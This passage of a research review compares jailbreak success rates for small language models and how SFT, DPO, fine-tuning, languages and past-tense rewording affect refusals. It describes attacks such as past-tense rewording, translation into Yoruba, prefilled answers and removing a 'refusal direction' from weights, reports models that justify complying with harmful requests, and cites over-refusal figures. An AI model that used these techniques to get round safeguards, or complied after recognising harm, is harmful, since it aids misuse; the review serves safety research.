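| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 12.9% | 7.9% | 40.5% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 14.3% | 0.8% | 43.2% | 50.4% |
| Phi-3 mini | 14.3% | 1.4% | 33.0% | 28.8% |
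| MobileLLaMA 1.4B | 77.1% | 30.8% | 53.5% | 35.1% |

Both surveys found a wide gap between the well-known families and MobileLLaMA on plain harmful requests, but their absolute figures differ greatly. In the smaller survey, Llama, Phi and Qwen models almost always refused such requests, while in the larger one they refused much less often. The choice of judge and the choice of questions may each explain part of the difference. Wang and colleagues included questions on topics such as financial and legal advice, which may give a model no reason to refuse.

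Yi and colleagues conclude that safety falls as models get smaller, and that the trend is clearer under jailbreaks. Their figures do not show this trend within model families. The jailbreak average rose with size in both Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, and in MiniCPM it was 35.9 per cent at 1 billion parameters, 29.9 at 2 billion and 35.1 at 4 billion. The overall trend they report therefore seems to come from differences between families.

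*GUARD-SLM* (Mia, Molto and colleagues, 2026) also reports that small models are more vulnerable, but it counts models with up to 8 billion parameters as small and tests none with fewer than 6 billion. Seven such models had average attack success rates of 43.8 to 74.0 per cent over nine jailbreaks. In two of three families, the larger version was safer. Llama 2's average rate fell from 43.8 per cent at 7 billion parameters to 32.7 per cent at 13 billion, and Qwen1.5's fell from 58.9 per cent at 7 billion to 38.4 per cent at 14 billion.

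Vicuna's average attack success rate rose instead, from 55.3 per cent at 7 billion parameters to 63.9 per cent at 13 billion. One attack, DeepInception, which hides the request in a story with several layers, is enough to account for the increase. Its success rate rose from 2.3 to 81.7 per cent, which adds 8.8 points to an average of nine attacks. Such averages depend heavily on which attacks the researchers choose and how they run them. GCG succeeded on less than 1 per cent of requests against six of the seven smaller models in *GUARD-SLM*, whereas Yi and colleagues report 80 per cent for all three Qwen2.5 models.

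### Why a ranking does not identify the technique

Wang and colleagues compare Phi-3 mini with the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Phi-3 was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens and Llama on 9 trillion, yet Phi-3 had a lower average attack success rate, 33.0 per cent against Llama's 39.3 per cent. Microsoft had selected Phi-3's data for "textbook" quality, which may have made the model safer. They offer this only as a hypothesis, because the two models also differ in architecture and safety training.

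The comparison cannot show which safety technique works better either. Under training methods, the survey lists pruning, distillation, SFT, reinforcement learning from human feedback and DPO for Meta's Llama 3.2, but only features of the architecture and software for Phi-3. Phi-3 mini is also larger, at 3.8 billion parameters. Its lead could come from its data, size, fine-tuning or any combination of these.

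The ranking is also uncertain. In Yi and colleagues' tests, Phi-3 was safer than Llama on plain requests but had a higher attack success rate under jailbreaks, 28.8 per cent against 23.5. A developer trying to infer the better training method from these surveys would reach opposite conclusions depending on which jailbreak average they used.

Wang and colleagues tested DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had learned to reason by imitating the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Its average attack success rate (ASR) was 28.9 per cent. It nearly always began its reasoning by working out how to do what the user had asked, even when the request was harmful. Two models of the same size that had learned explicit safety reasoning from the same family of teachers had average ASRs of 6.7 and 1.6 per cent. One of them was trained on the STAR-1 examples. The content of the examples seems to matter more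 than the use of a teacher. But the survey measured harmfulness, diversity and fluency, not over-refusal, so needless refusals could account for some of the improvement.

Yi and colleagues blame distillation for a larger gap. DeepSeek's distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama gave harmful answers to 47.4 per cent of plain requests, compared with 5.9 per cent for Meta's Llama 3 8B. But if DeepSeek started from the pre-trained Llama instead of the chat version, the model had little safety training for distillation to remove, and the reasoning examples did not provide it.

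The effect of compression is easier to isolate, because a developer can store the same trained weights at lower precision. Wang and colleagues found that this slightly lowered the attack success rate (ASR) of Qwen2.5 models, by up to 15.9 per cent with one method. Yi and colleagues also found no clear loss of safety in the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Storing a model at 4-bit precision so that it fits on a phone therefore does not seem to undo its safety training, at least in this family.

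### Safety scores after each training stage

Some developers release a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each stage of training. Consecutive checkpoints share their architecture, pre-training and all earlier fine-tuning, so a difference in safety between them must come from the latest stage or from chance.

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) published scores for three sizes of Llama 3.1 trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Their safety score averages six tests, and higher is safer.

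| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| 70 billion parameters | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| 405 billion parameters | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

At every model size, safety was highest after SFT, and DPO lowered it. DPO also made the models much better at ordinary conversation. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares answers with those of a reference model, the 8-billion-parameter model's win rate rose from 12.4 to 33.5 per cent. Its final safety score of 85.5, though lower than after SFT, was still well above the 75.2 of Meta's own chat version.

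Small models show a similar pattern. The larger survey includes three pairs of models in which one had SFT only and the other had SFT followed by DPO.

| Model | Plain questions, SFT | Plain questions, SFT and DPO | Average of 12 tests, SFT | Average of 12 tests, SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM 2B | 18.6% | 45.7% | 41.7% | 60.5% |
| H2O-Danube 1.8B | 61.4% | 60.0% | 53.3% | 62.7% |
| H2O-Danube2 1.8B | 41.4% | 51.4% | 55.7% | 62.7% |

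The average attack success rate rose by 7 to 19 points. Wang and colleagues noticed that the DPO models often began with a refusal and then complied. They suggest that the preference data rewarded general helpfulness and contained too few safety examples.

A shortage of safety prompts is a less obvious explanation for the decline in Tülu 3. Prompts about safety or about requests the model should refuse made up 12 per cent of the SFT prompts and 15 per cent of those available for DPO, although some models' DPO data left some of them out. But a safety prompt helps only if the preferred answer is the safer one. The DPO loss does not always cause a decline, since controlled experiments that used it with pairs chosen for safety produced large falls in ASR. The preference data are the most likely cause, and a developer could test this by keeping the loss and changing only the pairs.

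The last stage of Tülu 3 provides no evidence about AI feedback on safety. Its reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to mathematics problems, and no judge model scored refusals. The safety scores are also weaker evidence because Lambert and colleagues kept unseen tests for every other skill but not for safety. They chose their data and methods while watching the same six safety tests that they report.

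Latif and colleagues independently tested a later model, Olmo 3, with 7 billion parameters. Its developers trained an "Instruct" version for conversation and a "Think" version for explicit reasoning from the same pre-trained model, using SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning for each. The table shows the share of final answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 judged unsafe on two sets of harmful requests.

| Olmo 3 checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
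|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

SFT improved safety by far the most in both versions. DPO then raised the unsafe rate in both, and reinforcement learning lowered it again on SORRY-Bench. The final Instruct model is slightly less safe than its SFT checkpoint on SORRY-Bench and about twice as likely to give an unsafe answer on AILuminate. If the researchers used all 440 of SORRY-Bench's requests, the difference on that benchmark is about four answers and could be due to chance.

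An earlier 7-billion-parameter model from the same series is a partial exception. *OLMo* (2024) reports that it improved on ToxiGen, a test of hateful language, especially after DPO. ToxiGen doesn't measure compliance with harmful requests, so DPO could reduce hateful language while making the model more likely to comply with such requests.

Comparing checkpoints narrows the possible causes of a change but does not isolate the technique, because each stage brings new data as well as a new loss function. The order of stages may also matter, since DPO usually comes after SFT has corrected most failures. Apertus 1.5, an 8-billion-parameter model, could help separate these effects. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the model's released checkpoints in the order SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage. If safety also fell at this model's DPO checkpoint, the cause could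 not be that DPO came directly after SFT. Testing harmless requests as well would show whether a model that became less safe after DPO had also stopped refusing harmless questions.

### Reasoning modes and a small model from 2026

Qwen3 allows a still tighter comparison than consecutive checkpoints, because users can switch its reasoning on or off without changing the weights. In Latif and colleagues' tests, switching it on raised the share of unsafe final answers at every size:

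| Qwen3 size | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% |

The differences were statistically significant at the three smaller sizes. So reasoning alone does not make a small model safer, although training on safety reasoning can.

Latif and colleagues also tried to improve the safety of VibeThinker-3B, a 2026 version of Qwen2.5 3B trained for reasoning. Their method, ESPG, uses AI feedback but does not compute gradients. At each step, it creates 30 copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, and a judge model scores the copies' answers. ESPG then moves the model's weights towards the changes that scored well, while a penalty keeps the weights near their starting values.

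On harmful requests, the answer counts for three quarters of the reward and the visible reasoning for one quarter. If the model works out how to read the flatmate's messages and then refuses to explain, the reward is 0.75 instead of 1. On harmless requests, the reward depends on helpfulness. During training, the researchers use a system prompt to instruct the model to refuse harmful requests, so that some answers are safe enough to earn a high score. They remove this prompt for the final test.

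With only 30 different training prompts, ESPG lowered VibeThinker-3B's unsafe rate and preserved most of its math accuracy. However, Claude Opus 4.8 supplied the scores for both training and the final safety test, and Latif and colleagues leave it to later work to confirm the results with an independent judge.

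## Tests on attacks absent from training

No safety dataset covers every harmful request. Researchers therefore test models on held-out attacks, whose topic, type or language they kept out of the training data. A dataset can be broad in one of these respects and narrow in another. For example, a set of 10,000 English questions may cover thirty topics but only one language.

The table lists five ways in which a test can be new, with a harmless prompt that serves as a control for each.

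| What is new in the test | Training data | New harmful prompt | Harmless control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Requests to spy on people | A request to help with fraud | A question about avoiding fraud |
| Wording | Questions in the present tense | The same question about the past | A harmless question about the past |
| Attack family | Role-play | A request disguised by an unusual format | A harmless request in that format |
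| Language | English | The request in Yoruba | A harmless request in Yoruba |
| Access to the model | Ordinary prompts | A request to a model whose activations the attacker edits | A harmless request to the edited model |

### A shared feature or a mismatch

The main argument that narrow training can reach further is that many refusals depend on the same internal feature. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, looked for this feature by comparing a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts:

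r = (average activation on harmful prompts) − (average activation on harmless prompts)

The result is a candidate "refusal direction" for one layer and token position. To test it, the researchers scale r to length 1, which gives r̂, and remove the part of every activation x that lies along it:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) · r̂

If r̂ = (1, 0) and x = (3, 4), the new activation is (0, 4). If removing the direction in every layer stops a model from refusing, its refusals depended on that direction. Safety training would then only need to make harmful content activate the direction, whatever form the content takes, so it would not need an example of every attack.

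Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, argue the opposite: pre-training uses far more varied text than safety training, so a model learns to follow instructions in many forms that its safety data doesn't cover. They call this mismatched generalisation. Their clearest example is a standard text encoding that large models learn to read in pre-training. A model may understand a harmful request in this encoding and answer it, because it has learned to refuse only requests in ordinary text.

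They describe a second weakness, competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these goals conflict, for instance by forbidding the phrases that normally begin a refusal. Attacks based on the two weaknesses succeeded on over 96 per cent of the prompts tested against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, leading models of early 2023. Those models are now obsolete, but the argument applies to any model whose safety data do not cover all its abilities.

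More recent papers build on the idea of mismatched generalisation. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) examines which domains of language a model's training covers. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) predicts that attacks a model resists individually can succeed when combined, because the combination is less like anything in the safety data.

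Both arguments can be true of the same model, since a refusal direction gives no protection against a prompt that fails to activate it. For small models, mismatched generalisation also depends on ability. A model that cannot read an encoding cannot answer a harmful request written in it, but it may lose this accidental protection if its general skills improve. Wei and colleagues therefore argue that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model.

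### New topics and attack styles

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues held out both topics and attack styles from training. Their Egida dataset contains 2,949 harmful requests from nine public collections, combined with 20 jailbreak styles. The training data covered 11 styles and six broad topics, including cybercrime and hate. The test data covered the other nine styles and three different topics: illegal weapons and substances, non-violent crimes, and health.

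They trained two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen2.5 models with DPO, on 2,153 to 6,410 pairs each. ASR on the held-out prompts fell by 10 to 30 per cent (apparently percentage points). Most of the improvement came from the first 2,000 pairs, although the 7-billion-parameter Qwen kept improving steadily with more. The longest run for a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters took 1.6 hours on one graphics processor, which would cost about $3 to rent. The rental cost for the models of 70 and 72 billion parameters was about $20.

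The researchers also varied the number of topics and attack styles in training. More variety lowered the ASR in some cases, but not significantly, and the amount of data mattered more. This supports the shared-feature argument, because if a model had to learn each attack style separately, training on eight styles should have protected it much better than training on one.

However, the held-out styles were partly familiar. One of the nine came from the same family as two of the training styles, and all nine were templates in readable text. ASR differed little between held-out topics but considerably between held-out styles, and the most successful style varied by model. Training thus seems to carry over more evenly to new topics than to new attacks. Llama-Guard-3-8B both approved the safe training answers and scored the tests, so an independent judge might find a smaller improvement.

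The researchers measured over-refusal with OR-Bench, a large set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Over-refusal stayed fairly stable in three of the four models. The 70-billion-parameter Llama became the safest of the four, but with close to 4,000 pairs it also refused more than 20 per cent of the harmless prompts. In a separate experiment with 50,000 training examples, the 8-billion-parameter Llama refused up to 35 per cent of the prompts in the main set and 70 per cent in a harder one.

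Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues advise against adding harmless examples, because every mixture they tried gave a higher attack success rate (ASR) than harmful prompts alone. WildJailbreak's results suggest the opposite, but it added harmless requests written like jailbreaks, while the Egida mixtures used general preference pairs. The Egida team compared its mixtures only on ASR, so a developer who also counts needless refusals could reasonably reject the advice.

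### The same request in the past tense

*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) tested a much smaller change. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did these things in the past. Each request had 20 attempts, and the attack counted as a success if at least one produced a harmful answer. The table gives ASRs as judged by GPT-4. R2D2 is a version of the Zephyr model trained to resist GCG.

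| Model | Plain request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini, 3.8 billion | 6% | 82% | 39% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

Phi-3 mini, the only model in the table known to be below 5 billion parameters, refused nearly all plain requests and failed on most of the reworded ones. R2D2's training against GCG did little to protect it from requests reworded in another tense. Llama did best, but it ran with a system prompt that encouraged refusals.

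The absolute figures depend on the judge. For Phi-3 mini in the past tense, the success rate was 82 per cent with GPT-4 as the judge, but 41 per cent with a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. These rates also count a request as successful if any of 20 attempts works, so 82 per cent is compatible with an average rate per attempt as low as 8 per cent. Even without retries, past-tense requests succeeded 57 per cent of the time on GPT-4o, a large commercial model, compared with 1 per cent for plain requests.

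The attack worked on almost every request about hacking or fraud, but less often on requests about harassment, disinformation and adult content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests on these last three topics contain more conspicuous words, which are often enough on their own to trigger a refusal. If so, refusal depends partly on vocabulary, and the internal feature behind it is less general than the shared-feature argument requires.

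They then tried to remove the weakness from GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal. They tested it on the other 50 requests. Between runs, they varied how many ordinary conversations they mixed into the training data.

| Refusals in the training data | Past-tense ASR | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
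| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A model can evidently learn to refuse a new form of request from a few hundred examples and generalize to requests it has not seen. The last three mixtures had almost the same attack success rate (ASR), but over-refusal nearly tripled across them.

### When a lower ASR only means more refusals

A fall in ASR on a new attack may only mean that the model refuses more of everything. Suppose a model has an ASR of a and an over-refusal rate of o, and training makes it refuse a random share q of the requests it used to answer, harmful or not. The two rates become:

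new ASR = a · (1 − q)

new over-refusal = o + (1 − o) · q

Random refusals would have to block 68 per cent of the requests GPT-3.5 would otherwise answer (q = 0.68) to lower its attack success rate (ASR) from 74 to 24 per cent. Over-refusal would then rise from 3 to about 69 per cent, but in the run with 2 per cent refusals it rose only to 6 per cent. Most of the drop in ASR must therefore have come from refusing harmful requests selectively, at least relative to the harmless prompts in the test.

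Those harmless prompts covered similar topics to the harmful ones, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion do not describe rewriting them in the past tense, so the model could have learned to refuse any question about how people used to do something. Asking it how people kept their letters private in the nineteenth century would help rule this out. The most informative control is a harmless request in the same form as the attack, as in the last column of the first table.

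Over-refusal can concentrate on prompts that look like the attacks in training, as it did in the unmixed runs of *Self-Mined Hardness*. The Egida experiments used OR-Bench prompts without jailbreak templates, so they could have missed this kind of over-refusal.

### Fifty examples of safety reasoning

In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested how well a very small amount of safety data protects against several unseen attacks. They studied models that become unsafe after training on harmless mathematics or code. Such a model often identifies a request as harmful in its written reasoning, then justifies complying, for instance by assuming that the user is a security professional.

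As a remedy, they added 50 of the 1,000 STAR-1 examples to the 1,000 scientific reasoning examples used to train Qwen2.5 7B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The 50 examples contain no jailbreaks. The table compares models trained with and without those 50 examples.

| Test | Qwen, without | Qwen, with | Llama, without | Llama, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests (StrongREJECT) | 80.2% | 4.9% | 81.7% | 8.1% |
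| Jailbreak template | 85.4% | 14.3% | 87.2% | 16.7% |
| Past tense | 88.6% | 16.8% | 89.4% | 17.2% |
| Attacker supplies the opening | 92.1% | 14.6% | 93.8% | 14.4% |
| WildJailbreak | 90.7% | 19.7% | 94.1% | 24.6% |

The benefit extended to every attack, including the past-tense attack, but it was only partial. The Qwen model failed about three times as often on the first three attacks as on plain requests, and four times as often on WildJailbreak. Adding more examples of the same kind would probably not help much. A model trained on all 1,000 STAR-1 examples had a WildJailbreak ASR of 21.4 per cent, only 3.2 points below the Llama model trained on 50, although their training stages also differed. Yong and Bach conclude that safety reasoning data need to include adversarial prompts.

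Both models had gone through safety training before the reasoning training damaged its effects. The 50 examples may therefore have restored an old behaviour, which is easier than teaching a new one. A small model that has never learned to refuse would probably need more examples. The results on unseen attacks also don't include refusal rates for harmless requests in the same style, so a general increase in caution could explain some of the fall.

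### Other languages

To test language by itself, Wang and colleagues translated the same 572 harmful prompts from English into 13 other languages. Three instruction-tuned models answered them, and the classifier WildGuard decided whether each answer, translated back into English, was a refusal. These are the shares of harmful prompts that the models did not refuse:

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
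|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| German | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Japanese | 25.0% | 22.2% | 5.4% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

In German, Spanish, French and Italian, Llama refused almost as reliably as in English. In Yoruba, a West African language with tens of millions of speakers, it complied with 82.9 per cent of the prompts. These results support both arguments about generalisation, depending on the language.

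Some of the compliant answers may have been useless to an attacker. WildGuard's label separates refusals from all other answers, and a model that is weak in Yoruba may only translate the request, as Vicuna often did in Nguyen and colleagues' tests. A rubric that scores content would show what share of the 82.9 per cent gave harmful help.

The refusal direction carried over well between languages. Removing the direction found with English prompts made the models comply far more often in every language. Removing directions found with German, Chinese or Thai prompts had the same effect, and compliance approached or exceeded 90 per cent in the languages where the models normally refused. Adding the English direction to Gemma's activations reduced compliance to zero in most languages, but in Yoruba it fell only from 58 to 28 per cent.

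Although all these languages share a refusal direction, models refuse less in some of them. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the models separating harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English. The harmful prompts that the models answered had activations between the two groups. When the researchers moved those activations towards those of the refused prompts, the models refused nearly all of these prompts.

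They measured the separation with the silhouette score, which is higher when each group is compact and far from the other. English had the highest score in all three models. Among the five languages with published scores in Gemma, compliance rose as the score fell, as the explanation predicts, and Yoruba had the lowest score and the most compliance. In Llama, however, Yoruba scored higher than German (0.32 against 0.22), yet the model complied with 82.9 per cent of prompts in Yoruba and 3.5 per cent in German. Poor separation may be part of the explanation, but this score does not reliably predict which languages are unsafe.

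Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out that preference training tends to generalize to other languages but fails when a request is rephrased in the past tense. To a person, a translated request looks much less like the original than a past-tense one does. How similar two prompts look is therefore a poor guide to whether safety training will generalize from one to the other.

### Access to the weights, and model size

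The shared direction helps refusals carry over to new languages, but anyone who has the weights can remove it and disable refusals in many languages at once.

Training on text offers some protection against attackers with partial control. In Yong and Bach's experiment, attacks that supplied the opening of the answer succeeded over 90 per cent of the time before safety training and less than 15 per cent after it. Changes to a model's internal vectors are harder to defend against. Even the triplet loss, which trains those vectors directly, did not stop every embedding attack. An ASR measured on a fixed set of prompts may also understate the risk from attackers who adapt to the defence.

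*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) describes earlier findings on whether larger models resist new attacks better as unresolved. Some experiments found better resistance in larger models, and one suggested that more computation per answer helps reliably, but other problems got worse with scale. The paper also warns against drawing conclusions from a few model sizes at a fixed level of computation, because attack success rates could change drastically if the attacker or the defender used more computation.

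Wei and colleagues expect size alone not to help, because competing objectives come from the training goals, which stay the same in a larger model, and a larger model's additional abilities can widen the gap between what it can do and what the safety data cover. The survey of 59 small models fits this argument, since an elaborate attack template worked better on the larger members of several families. The Egida results are mixed. The larger models were significantly safer before the added DPO, but after training on 1,000 pairs, the 8-billion-parameter Llama was safer than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found nothing in the published training details to explain the difference between the families.

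### What ordinary fine-tuning does to safety

Companies often fine-tune small models further after release to adapt them to their own subjects. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) measured the effect on three models with 1.1 to 2.6 billion parameters. All the runs used LoRA, with training data from healthcare, law and finance. The safety test was 200 plain harmful requests from HarmBench. The figures below are averages over three runs on unaltered data, and they count every answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack.

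| Model | Before | Healthcare | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 100% | 97.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.5% | 11.8% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.5% | 13.3% | 10.2% | 11.2% |

TinyLlama refused almost nothing to begin with, so its refusals could hardly fall. For the other two models, the average rise was only 3.3 points. That average includes runs on data that Paramkusham had deliberately altered with misleading statements, which made no consistent difference.

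An earlier version of the paper reported that Llama's attack success rate reached 70.2 per cent after legal training. The fine-tuned model wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe, but the scoring program recognised only straight ones, so it counted refusals as successful attacks. Correcting this error lowered the figure to 10.2 per cent.

Paramkusham also tried three remedies, all with data from Anthropic's collection of preferred and rejected responses:

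- DPO after the domain training changed nothing. Its loss stayed near 0.693, or −log σ(0), which is the value when the model has not widened the gap between the two responses at all.
- Safety replay mixed preferred responses into the domain data. It raised the ASR of Gemma and Llama by 9.6 points on average, and by 44.7 points for Gemma on healthcare. Three Gemma runs on finance that differed only in their random seed ended at 2.0, 15.0 and 69.5 per cent.
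- Adapter merging added half of a separately trained safety adapter to the domain adapter. It raised the ASR by 1.3 points and lowered Gemma's score on TruthfulQA by a further 3.8 points.

The data probably caused much of this failure. Most of the preferred responses in the collection are helpful answers, not refusals, and the safety adapter alone raised Gemma's ASR from 1.5 to 24.5 per cent. The WildJailbreak team had similar trouble when it used preferred responses as examples to imitate. Replay also used over four times as much domain data in law and finance, so the effect of replay itself is hard to isolate. The experiment is a good reason to avoid general preference data for this purpose, but it does not show that replaying refusals would fail.

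Larger models can lose far more. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless examples from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. They started from Meta's chat version and from two copies they had trained further on safe answers. The table shows ASRs on HEx-PHI.

| Starting model | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
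|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat version | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
| 256 safety examples added | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 74.8% | 58.8% |
| About 10,000 safety examples added | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 67.6% | 31.2% |

A perfect score before fine-tuning is a poor predictor of how long the protection will last. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the model trained with 256 safety examples was less safe than the one trained with none. Using 10,000 safety examples reduced the loss of safety but did not prevent it. LoRA helped a great deal with 100 examples and much less with 5,000.

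Guo and colleagues argue that fine-tuning leaves the model's knowledge of harm intact but disrupts its ability to turn that knowledge into a refusal. They measured how sensitive the refusals were to small weight changes in each layer. In one part of the last layer, this sensitivity rose 11.2-fold after fine-tuning, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. Signals for refusal still grew through the later layers, but signals for compliance grew earlier and ended up stronger.

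Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. Copying the final layer's activation from the safe model restored 96.9 per cent of its preference for refusal, but that activation almost directly determines the next token, so copying it would have this effect wherever the damage occurred. Starting the answer with a refusal phrase also lowered the ASR, in one case from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent. But Qi and colleagues saw an even larger fall in a model with no safety training, so this result does not show that earlier safety training survived.

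Two other findings support the explanation better. Guo and colleagues brought the ASR back to zero with only 10 safety examples after the 100-example runs, and with 50 after the 5,000-example runs. Yong and Bach studied reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. These models gave harmful answers to 60 to 95 per cent of StrongREJECT requests, yet when asked, they correctly labelled 95 to 99 per cent of the same requests as unsafe.

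Guo and colleagues' LoRA runs with 5,000 examples did much more damage than Paramkusham's with 9,502 to 15,000, so LoRA can't be the whole reason Paramkusham's small models lost so little. The type of data may matter, because general instructions teach a model to comply with a wide range of requests, while much of the domain data consisted of multiple-choice or classification tasks. The adapters may matter too, because Paramkusham's changed only the attention layers, and Guo and colleagues locate the damage in the MLP layers. Fine-tuning one small model on the same data with each kind of adapter would test the adapter explanation.

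Guo and colleagues found that general ability mostly survived the quick repair, but they measured it with multiple-choice tests, which cannot show whether a model has started to refuse harmless requests. In the Arabic experiments by Zbib and colleagues, a short run of training on refusals alone caused severe over-refusal. A developer who repairs a model with 10 refusals should therefore test it for over-refusal with XSTest before release.
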